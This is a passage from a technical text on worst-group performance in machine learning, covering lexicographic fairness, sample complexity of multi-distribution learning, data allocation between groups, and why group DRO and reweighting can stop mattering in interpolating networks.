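All three models have the same worst-group risk. A *Pareto refinement* rules out A, because B and C are at least as good as A for every group and better for two. Choosing the minimax model with the lowest average risk then selects B. A power mean with positive weights and a finite $p$ would also rule out A, since any increase in a group's risk increases the objective.

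*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends concern for the worse-off beyond the single worst group. Its rule minimises the highest group risk, then the second highest among the models that remain, then the third, and so on. It selects C, because C's second-highest risk is 0.20 and B's is 0.28. This protects the second-worst group more than an average would, but leaves group 3 with a higher risk.

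The exact rule is very sensitive to small errors. In their example, one model has group risks of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has $0.5+2\alpha$, 0 and 0.5, where $\alpha$ is tiny. Only the first is minimax, so the lexicographic rule selects it. But if the developer overestimates the minimax risk by $\alpha$, the rule instead selects a random choice between the two models with equal probability, which has risks of $0.5+\alpha$, 0.25 and 0.25. An arbitrarily small error therefore halves the second-highest risk and raises the lowest from 0 to 0.25. To allow for such errors, they define an approximate version of the rule and give an algorithm that limits the sum of the two highest risks, then the sum of the three highest, and so on. The algorithm is provably efficient when the underlying training problem is convex.

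When risks are estimated, exact ties are rare and small differences may be noise. A developer can instead set the cap $\gamma$ slightly above the estimated minimax risk and minimise the average risk under it. If the average risk falls sharply as the cap loosens, the last small improvement for the worst group had substantially raised the risk for other groups.

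## Collecting data: how many examples each group needs

A model has to learn from a limited number of examples, however its developer balances average and worst-group performance. Developers can often influence where those examples come from. A hospital network can pay for more labels at one hospital than at another, and a speech company can record more speakers of one language. Deciding how to divide the effort is hard because examples from one group can also improve the model for others, and because nobody knows at the start which groups will be hard to learn.

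### Learning from groups on request

*Multi-distribution learning* is the theory of this problem. A learning algorithm can request a random labelled example from any group at any time, and can use the examples it already has to decide which group to sample next. With high probability, it must produce a predictor $f$ that satisfies

$$\max_i R_i(f)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\max_i R_i(h)+\varepsilon,$$

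where $\mathcal H$ is the chosen class of models and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error above the minimax risk. The cost is the total number of examples from all groups. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, introduced the problem for the case in which one model is right for everyone.

The results depend on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with nine features and an intercept has $d=10$. To learn a single group, an algorithm needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples if some classifier in the class is always right, and about $d/\varepsilon^2$ if none is. These rates and the numbers below leave out constants and logarithms, so they can help compare strategies but not decide how many examples to collect.

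### Why pooling wastes data

Suppose that some classifier in the class is right on every example from every group. The obvious plan is to draw equally from all $k$ groups and train on the pool. Each group then has weight $1/k$, so an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows one group an error of $k\varepsilon$. To guarantee $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the developer has to push the average error down to $\varepsilon/k$, which takes

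$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon/k}=\frac{dk}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. That is as many as it would take to train $k$ separate models with $d/\varepsilon$ examples each, so the guarantee gains nothing from the shared data.

An algorithm that chooses its samples as it goes needs only about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 110,000 instead of 10 million. The algorithm uses 100,000 of these to learn the classifier once and the other 10,000 to check it on each group. Checking takes about 100 examples per group because a classifier with an error of 1% makes only about one mistake in that many.

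The adaptive algorithm is simple:

1. Draw examples from an equal mixture of the groups still on the list, and train a classifier with an average error of at most $\varepsilon/2$ on that mixture.
2. Test the classifier on fresh examples from each of those groups.
3. Assign the classifier to every group on which its error is at most $\varepsilon$, and take those groups off the list.
4. Repeat with the remaining groups.

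Each round trains to an average error of at most $\varepsilon/2$, so no more than half of the remaining groups can have an error above $\varepsilon$. The others leave the list, so seven rounds are enough for 100 groups. Because test results are uncertain, *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) uses a target of $\varepsilon/16$ instead of $\varepsilon/2$. That change alone makes the training samples several times larger than the simple formula gives.

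This procedure can give different groups different classifiers, so it doesn't help if an example's group is unknown at prediction time. To get a single classifier, an algorithm can increase the weight of the groups on which the latest classifier does badly, instead of dropping the others, and take a majority vote of all the classifiers at the end. Suppose three quarters of the classifiers have an error of at most $\tau$ on some group. Even if the remaining quarter are always wrong, the vote is wrong only when at least a third of the good classifiers are also wrong, which happens on at most a fraction $3\tau$ of the group's examples.

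Blum and colleagues compared the number of examples needed for $k$ groups with the number needed for one. The ratio was of order $\ln k$ with a classifier for each group and $\ln^2 k$ with a single shared classifier. In *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018) reduced the ratio for a shared classifier to order $\ln k$ and proved that no algorithm can improve on that order when $k$ is at most polynomial in $d$. For 100 groups, $\ln k$ is about 4.6, whereas the ratio for pooling is 100.

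### How many rounds of collection

Adaptive sampling takes time because each round may involve recruiting patients or hiring annotators, and the next round can't start until the results are in. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) worked out how much adaptive sampling reduces the number of examples needed when there are few rounds. When a perfect classifier exists, $r$ rounds require about $dk^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, where $c$ is between 1 and 2, plus the examples needed to check each group. Reaching the lowest possible total takes about $\log k$ rounds, but three rounds reduce it to about $d\sqrt k/\varepsilon$. In the running example, that is about 1 million examples, a tenth of what a single round needs.

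The proof that extra rounds matter uses groups whose difficulty the learner doesn't know in advance. With the same $d$ and $k$, suppose that one group takes 1,000 examples to learn, ten groups take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each. Examples from one group give no information about the right labels in another.

| Rounds | Strategy | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 from every group | 100,000 |
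| Two | 100 from every group, then 1,000 from the one still unlearned | 11,000 |
| Three | 10 from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 still unlearned, then 1,000 from the last | 3,100 |

Collecting all the data in a single round takes more examples than necessary because the developer has to collect as many from every group as the hardest group would need. The developer can avoid most of the excess by taking a small pilot sample from each group, then collecting one or two larger rounds from the groups on which the model still does badly.

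### When no classifier is perfect

In most applications, every classifier makes some mistakes, and the best one for one group may not be the best for another. Taking groups off the list no longer works, because low error on some groups can offset high error on others in the average. For example, if the minimax error is 0.2, a classifier can have an average error of 0.2 while most groups are above 0.2 and a few are at zero. This offsetting cannot happen when the minimax error is zero, because no group can have an error below zero.

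Most algorithms for this case treat learning as a game. In each round, one player raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss, and the other fits a classifier to the weighted mixture of groups. The final predictor picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. It can beat any single classifier, for the reason given in the earlier discussion of dents in the frontier.

For some years it was unclear how many examples this takes. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, noted that every algorithm needs at least about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$, but that the best known algorithms needed an additional $dk/\varepsilon$ or $d/\varepsilon^4$. Two independent papers closed the gap that December. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reached $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution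 learning* (2023) reached it up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of $k/\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm is more practical, because it needs only a routine that minimises average loss on a weighted dataset. The other algorithm can take exponential time even with such a routine.

In the running example, the rate comes to 11 million examples, compared with 1 billion for equal samples fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues explain that fixed budgets waste data because the developer has to set them before knowing how hard each group is to learn. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm that must return a single classifier from the class needs about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples in the hardest cases, so adaptive sampling saves nothing in those cases.

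The figure of 11 million is a worst case over all possible minimax errors. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, prove a rate of

$$\frac{(d+k)(\nu+\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\nu$ is the minimax error. It equals $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ when $\nu=0$ and approaches $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ when $\nu$ is large. If the best classifier has a worst-group error of 5%, the running example needs 660,000 examples.

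The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle here than when a perfect classifier exists. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is tens of thousands in the running example. Haghtalab and colleagues modify it to need only about $\sqrt k$ rounds, or 10 before logarithmic factors, with nearly the same number of examples. They also show that using far fewer rounds would require a different kind of algorithm.

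### Why noisy labels make checking expensive

Real data often fall between these cases. One rule may be right for every group, but the labels contain random mistakes, as when tired radiologists mark some scans wrongly. If each label is wrong with probability at most $\eta<1/2$, learning from a single group takes about $d/(\varepsilon(1-2\eta))$ examples, which still grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Without noise, $k$ groups need about $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ examples, and the single-group result suggests that about the same number might be enough with noise.

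Hanashiro and colleagues prove that each group needs more examples when labels are noisy, because noise makes a classifier much harder to check. Without noise, a single mistake proves that the classifier is imperfect. With a quarter of the labels wrong ($\eta=0.25$), a perfect classifier disagrees with 25% of them and a classifier with $\varepsilon=0.01$ of avoidable error disagrees with 26%. Telling the two apart takes about $(\varepsilon+\eta)/\varepsilon^2=2{,}600$ examples per group, compared with 100 without noise. The number of examples needed for learning only doubles.

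There is a way round this if the developer already has a nearly perfect classifier for the group. Both classifiers can then label the same examples, and most of the noise cancels in the comparison, as it did for regret. But learning that reference for each group takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no third method beats both of these. With a quarter of the labels wrong, any algorithm needs at least about

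$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\min\left\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\frac d\varepsilon\right\}$$

examples, even if it may give each group its own classifier.

The hard case in the proof is a group that may contain exceptions to the usual rule. The exceptions are scattered among many rare inputs, and together they add $\varepsilon$ to the error of a classifier that misses them. The algorithm rarely sees the same rare input twice, so it cannot average out the noise in that input's label. Since any of the $k$ groups could be the one with exceptions, the algorithm has to search them all.

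The table compares the costs for $d=1{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

| Labels | Each group learned separately | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier is always right | 10 million | 110,000 |
| One classifier is best for all, but a quarter of the labels are wrong | 20 million | 460,000 |
| No assumption about the labels | 1 billion | 11 million |

With noisy labels, sharing data still greatly reduces the number of examples needed if the model is complex, but it may not if the model is simple. With $d=10$, separate training would take about 200,000 examples and the adaptive method about 262,000, mostly for checking. When the noise levels are known, the algorithm of Hanashiro and colleagues therefore starts by comparing how many examples each method would need, and trains separately if that takes fewer.

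These figures apply when the developer either knows each group's noise level or wants only to match the minimax error. A developer who wants low regret in every group has to match each group's own lowest error, which is unknown. That can require a further $k\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ examples, which is no more than the number needed for checking unless $d$ is greater than $1/\varepsilon^2$.

Choosing which examples to label does not remove the need for labels for checking either. Zhang and Zhou study algorithms that request labels only for the informative examples, and they do not count the unlabelled ones. Such an algorithm can still need about $k\nu/\varepsilon^2$ labels when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\nu$, if it must return a classifier from the class.

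### Turning a random predictor into a fixed one

The algorithms that reach $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ return a random choice among classifiers. Drawing one classifier at the start and using it for every case can lose the guarantee completely. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example with $k$ groups, each consisting of a single input, and $k$ classifiers, each wrong on a different input. Choosing a classifier at random for each case gives every group an error of $1/k$, whereas using any one classifier throughout is always wrong for one group.

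A majority vote would fix the problem in that example, but not in general, because groups may disagree about the right label for the same input. Suppose there are three inputs, which form three pairs. For each pair, one group always labels both inputs "yes" and another always labels both "no". Tossing a coin for each case gives all six groups an error of 1/2. A fixed classifier has to give at least two of the three inputs the same label, so it gets every case from one of the groups wrong.

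With more inputs and larger sets, a fixed classifier may be able to match the coin by labelling half of each set "yes" and half "no". Deciding whether such a labelling exists is a hard problem called discrepancy minimisation. Larsen and colleagues use this problem's hardness to prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no algorithm can always find in reasonable time a fixed classifier with the same guarantee, unless the classifier is very slow to run. This holds even if the algorithm knows every group's distribution exactly.

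The difficulty disappears if the probability of each label, given the input, is the same in every group. In that case, Larsen and colleagues draw one classifier at random for each possible input and always use its answer for that input. With many inputs, the lucky and unlucky draws nearly cancel within each group. A few very common inputs could prevent this, so the algorithm first finds them and handles them separately. The conversion requires about $k/\varepsilon^2$ additional examples. Two patients with identical records now get the same decision, which answers the main objection to random predictors in medicine. Patients whose records differ slightly may still get different decisions.

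*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reaches a similar result for overlapping groups within one population, such as older patients and patients of a particular clinic. The input determines which groups a person belongs to, so two groups cannot have different label probabilities for the same input. If the inputs have an order that a computer can calculate, an efficient algorithm can use about as few examples as any method could to produce a fixed predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the best classifier for that group.

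That guarantee weights each group's excess error by the group's share of the population. Guaranteeing the same accuracy within a group that makes up 1% of the population can therefore take 10,000 times as many examples. The factor falls to 100 if each person belongs to a limited number of groups and the algorithm can list them. That is about how many people a developer has to sample at random to find one member of such a group. Okoroafor also shows that, under these conditions, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups a person belongs to, so adding more overlapping groups takes few extra examples, while including very small ones takes many.

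### Dividing a fixed budget

The developer often has to choose the sample sizes before seeing any results. Fallah and colleagues derive a rule for choosing them in linear regression with two groups and squared error. In their setting, the developer has already chosen weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the mixture risk and wants to estimate the best shared model as accurately as possible from $n=n_1+n_2$ examples.

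Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the noise in group $i$'s outcomes and $\rho_i$ the spread of its inputs. If the developer knows how the inputs vary, and they vary equally in all directions, the average loss from estimation is proportional to

$$\frac{(w_1\sigma_1\rho_1)^2}{n_1}+\frac{(w_2\sigma_2\rho_2)^2}{n_2},
\qquad\text{which is lowest when}\qquad
\frac{n_1}{n_2}=\frac{w_1\sigma_1\rho_1}{w_2\sigma_2\rho_2}.$$

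A group needs more examples if its errors matter more, its outcomes are noisier or its inputs vary more. Varied inputs make a group's coefficients easier to estimate, but the group still needs more examples because any error in the coefficients leads to larger prediction errors for that group, and because its coefficients have more influence on the shared model. The rule resembles *Neyman allocation*, which survey statisticians use to decide how many people to interview in each part of a population.

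If the groups differ only in noise, and group 2's is twice as large, the rule calls for taking two thirds of the examples from group 2, but an even split would raise the loss from estimation by only 11%. If they differ only in their weights, 0.9 and 0.1, the rule calls for taking 90% from group 1, and an even split would raise the loss by 64%. In one of Fallah and colleagues' simulations, the best share for the first group was about 0.71, close to the theoretical prediction of 0.73.

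The answer changes if the developer also has to learn how the inputs vary. The best shared model is a compromise between the two groups' own best models, and each group's pull on the compromise depends on the spread of its inputs. Misjudging that spread does no harm if the groups' own models are the same, and a lot of harm if they are far apart. It adds a second loss proportional to

$$\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)\lVert\beta_1-\beta_2\rVert^2,$$

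where $\beta_i$ is group $i$'s best set of coefficients. This term is lowest when the two samples are equal, provided that extreme inputs are about equally common in both groups.

The more the groups differ, therefore, the closer their sample sizes should be to equal, even if the developer gives one group far more weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first loss is proportional to $0.81/n_1+0.01/n_2$, which alone would make group 1's best share of the examples 90%. If the second loss is $0.2(1/n_1+1/n_2)$ in the same units, that share falls to 69%. If the second loss is five times as large, the share falls to 57%.

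A lender may have application forms for the whole market but repayment records for only a few thousand borrowers. The forms show how the inputs vary, so the lender can follow the first rule. Without the forms, if repayment depends on different things in different groups, the lender should collect similar numbers of repayment records from each group.

All this assumes that examples from both groups cost the same and that the weights are fixed. For a minimax model, the right weights depend on the group risks, which the developer doesn't yet know, so a pilot sample is useful here too.

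### How estimation error moves losses between groups

A sample large enough to get the average right may still be too small to get each group's risk right. Return to the model that outputs one number $t$, with $R_1=t^2$ and $R_2=(t-1)^2$. With equal weights, the best model is $t=0.5$, where both risks are 0.25. Suppose that, because of limited data, the developer ends up with $t=0.5+\delta$ instead. Then

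$$R_1=0.25+\delta+\delta^2,\qquad R_2=0.25-\delta+\delta^2,\qquad \tfrac12(R_1+R_2)=0.25+\delta^2.$$

With $\delta=0.05$, group 1's risk rises to 0.3025 and group 2's falls to 0.2025, but the average rises only to 0.2525. Where the weighted average is lowest, the groups' weighted slopes cancel, so a small error changes the average very little. Each group's own risk still has a slope there, so it changes in proportion to the error. Fallah and colleagues prove that the same holds for linear regression in general.

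The error in the coefficients and the resulting change in each group's risk typically shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, while the excess average risk shrinks as $1/n$. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the excess average risk to a quarter but only halves the change in each group's risk. In the example, the worst-group risk is $0.25+|\delta|+\delta^2$, so a developer who cares about the worst group needs far more data than one who cares about the average to reach the same precision.

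Fallah and colleagues show that a given group has close to an even chance of doing better under the estimated model than under the ideal one when samples are large, the spread of the inputs is known, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The two groups cannot both do better, because the weighted average can only get worse.

Two groups with equal sample sizes can still have different expected increases in risk from estimation error. Both groups share the model's error, but it raises risk more for the group whose inputs vary more. In a simulation with 30 examples per group, the group whose inputs had 2.5 times the spread had a clearly larger average increase in risk. When the spreads were equal and the sample sizes were 50 and 30, the two increases were about the same.

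### Balanced data are not the only good choice

A common rule of thumb is to collect the same number of examples from each group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* tests whether that is necessary in the theoretical model with one reliable and one spurious feature, where the label and the spurious feature define four groups. It calculates the best classifier's accuracy for each of 117,649 ways of dividing the training data among the groups. Equal groups gave an average accuracy of 92.1% over the four groups. The best tenth of the divisions reached at least 91.8%, and many of them were far from equal.

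So if examples from one group are expensive, a developer may be able to stop well short of balance and lose almost nothing. The paper also calculates which change in the groups' shares would raise average group accuracy fastest, using an estimate of how easy each feature is to detect. From some starting points, that direction is quite different from the direction towards balance. The researchers started from three such points and added or removed data in small steps on image and text datasets. The calculated direction improved accuracy fastest each time, though they had chosen the starting points because the theory predicted a large advantage there.

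They also resampled a synthetic version of Waterbirds to match the calculated shares. Repeating examples from small groups until all four groups were the same size left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, about the same as with no resampling. Repeating them to reach the calculated shares raised it to 54.1%. The paper also reports results for discarding examples from large groups, but at least one of its figures for balancing the groups this way must be wrong, because the average group accuracy (77.7%) is lower than the worst-group accuracy (83.7%).

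The estimates of how easy each feature is to detect can be poor on noisy data, and the calculation becomes complicated with more than two features. The method also aims to raise the average of the group accuracies, and the researchers have no general proof that this raises the lowest one. A developer who uses the method to protect the worst group should collect data in batches and check that the lowest accuracy is rising before paying for the next batch.

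## Training for the worst group, and why it can fail in large networks

Training for average risk is straightforward because each example has a fixed weight in the objective. Worst-group risk depends only on the group with the highest risk, which can change after every training step. Group DRO accounts for this by adjusting the groups' weights as the model learns. It works well with models that cannot fit all their training data, but in larger networks it can produce nearly the same model as ERM.

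### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_i$. The weights start out equal and always sum to one. Each round then has four steps:

1. Measure the current model's loss $L_i$ on each group.
2. Multiply each weight $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta L_i)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_i q_iL_i$.

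For example, suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$ and $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$, so the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses never changed, group 2's weight would reach 0.69 after two rounds and 0.98 after ten. Normally the extra weight makes the model improve on group 2, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

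Measuring every group's full loss in each round would be slow, so the practical version picks a group uniformly at random and draws an example from it. It then updates that group's weight and scales the gradient step by the new weight. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group in each round, was unstable in some settings.

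If the loss is convex, the method provably works. After $T$ rounds, take the average of the parameters from all the rounds. The expected gap between that model's worst-group risk and the minimax risk is at most

$$2k\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log k)}{T}},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and the three constants limit the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Four times as many rounds halve the bound, and twice as many groups slightly more than double it. When the examples come from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers only the losses on that set. Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their losses are not convex.

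### Reweighting, subsampling and last-layer retraining

Simpler methods fix the balance between groups in advance. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a constant that is larger for rarer groups, usually so that every group has the same total weight. Drawing examples from each group equally often has the same effect on average. *Subsampling* discards examples from larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest.

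Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest can waste most of the data. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so only 224 would remain. On CelebA, 5,548 of 162,770 would remain. MultiNLI has six groups, the smallest with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, so 9,126 would remain.

*Last-layer retraining* starts from a network trained with ERM. The developer freezes everything except the final linear layer and retrains that layer on examples the network has not seen. In *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), these held-out examples come from each group in equal numbers. DFR relies on the network having learned both the reliable and the spurious features, with only the last layer weighting them wrongly. It needs group labels only for the held-out examples, whereas group DRO needs them for the whole training set.

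*Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) calculates how reweighting and subsampling compare when the developer retrains only the last layer. The analysis covers two classes, one rarer than the other, with normally distributed features and squared loss. The table applies the paper's equations to a case where the rare class makes up 20% of the examples, there is one feature for every five examples, and the signal strength (half the distance between the class means) is 2.

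| Method | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Rare class weighted 4 times | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Rare class weighted 7 times | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Subsampling discards 60% of the data, which makes the common class much worse off and hardly helps the rare one. Reweighting keeps all the data. The usual weight is 4, because the common class is four times as large, but equal errors require a weight of 7. In general, that weight is

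$$\frac{2\pi_{\text{common}}-\delta}{2\pi_{\text{rare}}-\delta},$$

where each $\pi$ is a class's share of the examples and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With unlimited data, $\delta=0$ and the formula gives the usual ratio. When there are at least twice as many features as rare examples, no weight makes the errors equal.

Stromberg and colleagues prove that this weight gives the lowest worst-class error if raising a class's weight always lowers that class's error. That assumption can fail in their own model. If $\delta$ is 0.35 in the example, the formula gives a weight of 25 and an error of 10.3% on both classes, while the usual weight of 4 gives errors of 9.1% and 5.8%. Their experiments on CelebA photographs confirm that smaller samples need larger weights than the usual ratio, but tuning the weight on held-out data seems safer than relying on the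 formula.

### When every training loss is near zero

Group DRO can fail when a network interpolates the training data, because the network is then already close to optimal for both the average and worst-group objectives. The algorithm also stalls when every training loss is near zero, because the multipliers in step 2 are all close to $e^0=1$, so the group weights barely change, and the gradients in step 4 vanish.

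Many networks fit the same training data. The training objective does not distinguish between them, even though they can perform very differently on new examples. Performance is usually worst for small groups, because a network can memorise a few training examples without learning anything that applies to others.

Sagawa and colleagues showed the problem in experiments published at a 2020 conference. They fine-tuned the image network ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

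| Training | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
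| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It did help on Waterbirds, although the networks trained with and without it both fitted every training example. The choice of objective can therefore still matter when both networks fit the training data perfectly and so do equally well on either objective.

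*Regularisation* means restricting a model so that it cannot fit the training data perfectly. The researchers tried two kinds. One was a penalty on large parameters, set to 10,000 times the default strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which reduced the image networks' passes through the data from 300 to 1 on Waterbirds and from 50 to 1 on CelebA, and BERT's from 20 to 3. Early stopping helped BERT, but the penalty did not.

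Under ERM, strong regularisation alone lowered test accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit all the training data, so it fitted the group that contributed least to the average loss poorly. Training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO under the same penalty. A developer who adds regularisation to protect a small group therefore also has to change the objective or the weighting of the examples.

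#### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, but not equally for every group. In the penalised Waterbirds network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_f\max_i\left\{L_i(f)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_i}}\right\}.$$

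This is the calibrated objective from earlier sections with $r_i=-C/\sqrt{n_i}$. At $C=2$, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, it adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group with 3,600. The model then has to reach a lower training loss on the small group before training shifts to other groups. The same terms would have no effect under ERM, because they would add a constant to the average loss.

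The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% with almost no change in the average. At $C=4$, the adjustment was too strong on Waterbirds, improving performance on small groups but worsening it on large ones.

#### Group DRO against fixed weights

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned all three methods by choosing the penalty and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

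| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, equal group weights | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal weights gave most of the benefit on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI they did slightly worse than ERM. The researchers suggest that equal weights overemphasised the rare group there. Group DRO avoids this because a group's weight stops growing once its loss is no longer high.

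The Waterbirds results probably overstate how well any method that needs tuning would work in practice. In the training set, 95% of birds appear on the matching background. The researchers split the validation birds equally between backgrounds, which makes it easier to see which settings help the rare groups. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set, which is what most developers have.

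### Why the weights can stop mattering

The experiments did not show whether a different weighting scheme could lead an interpolating network to a better solution. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings no scheme can. They consider any method that lowers a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes ERM, reweighting and group DRO.

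A linear model with three features and two training examples shows why. The majority example has features $x_1=(1,1,0)$ and label 1, and the minority example has $x_2=(1,0,1)$ and label $-1$. The model predicts $\theta\cdot x$, starts at $\theta=(0,0,0)$ and trains on squared error. Every gradient step adds some multiple of $x_1$ and some multiple of $x_2$ to the parameters, so they always have the form

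$$\theta=c_1x_1+c_2x_2=(c_1+c_2,\;c_1,\;c_2).$$

Fitting both labels requires $2c_1+c_2=1$ and $c_1+2c_2=-1$. The only solution is $c_1=1$ and $c_2=-1$, which gives $\theta=(0,1,-1)$. Other parameters also fit both labels, such as $(1,0,-2)$, but gradient descent cannot reach them from this starting point. Giving the minority example 100 times the weight changes the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

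The same argument applies to any linear model whose training error falls to zero, as long as no example's inputs are a linear combination of the others'. Zhai and colleagues checked this by training a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model converged to the same point under ERM, reweighting and group DRO.

They then extend the result to very wide networks. The parameters of such a network move so little during training that it behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. If training uses squared error and the example weights settle at positive values, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero as the width grows.

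A weak penalty does not change this. If a penalised network still gets its training loss below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unpenalised ERM network by at most about a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Cutting the training loss to a hundredth therefore cuts this bound to a tenth. Regularisation must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights can matter. In the early-stopped group DRO run on Waterbirds, for example, average training accuracy was only 80.1%.

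#### Classification with the logistic loss

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters of an interpolating classifier keep growing, and only their direction affects the predicted labels. Zhai and colleagues prove that in linear models this direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This classifier depends on the examples but not on their weights. They prove a similar result for wide networks, but only with a penalty weak enough that the network still fits the training data.

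The shape of the loss explains why the weights fade. Let $z$ be an example's margin, which is large when the model is confidently right. For large $z$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight $Q$ gives

$$Qe^{-z}=e^{-(z-\log Q)}.$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log100\approx4.6$ from the margin. This matters when margins are around 5 but makes little difference when they are around 500.

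### How to make the weights matter again

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights change how fast a linear model converges when a straight boundary can separate its training data. The developer can therefore keep some of the weights' effect by stopping training before it converges.

Another option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the negative results all concern losses with an exponential tail, like the logistic loss. If the loss falls like $1/z^m$ instead, a weight of $Q$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $Q^{1/m}$, and this factor stays the same as margins grow. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) calculates that, for linear classifiers with many features, the trained model's outputs on the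 weighted examples are larger by a factor of $Q^{1/(m+2)}$. With a weight of 16, that factor is 2 when $m=2$ and about 1.4 when $m=6$.

*Logit adjustment* changes the loss so that the classifier must leave larger margins around smaller groups. Some versions add a constant to the classifier's outputs during training, and others multiply the outputs by a constant. Zhai and colleagues explain that multiplying changes the classifier that training eventually reaches, while adding changes only the path training takes to get there.

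They also recommend more data, data augmentation and pretraining on large datasets. In their theory, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting parameters, so a developer who cannot influence the model by reweighting the examples can still do so by changing the examples or the starting parameters.

Last-layer retraining avoids the problem more simply. If there are more held-out examples than features and the classes overlap, a linear layer cannot fit every example, so the example weights keep their effect. Stromberg and colleagues study this case.

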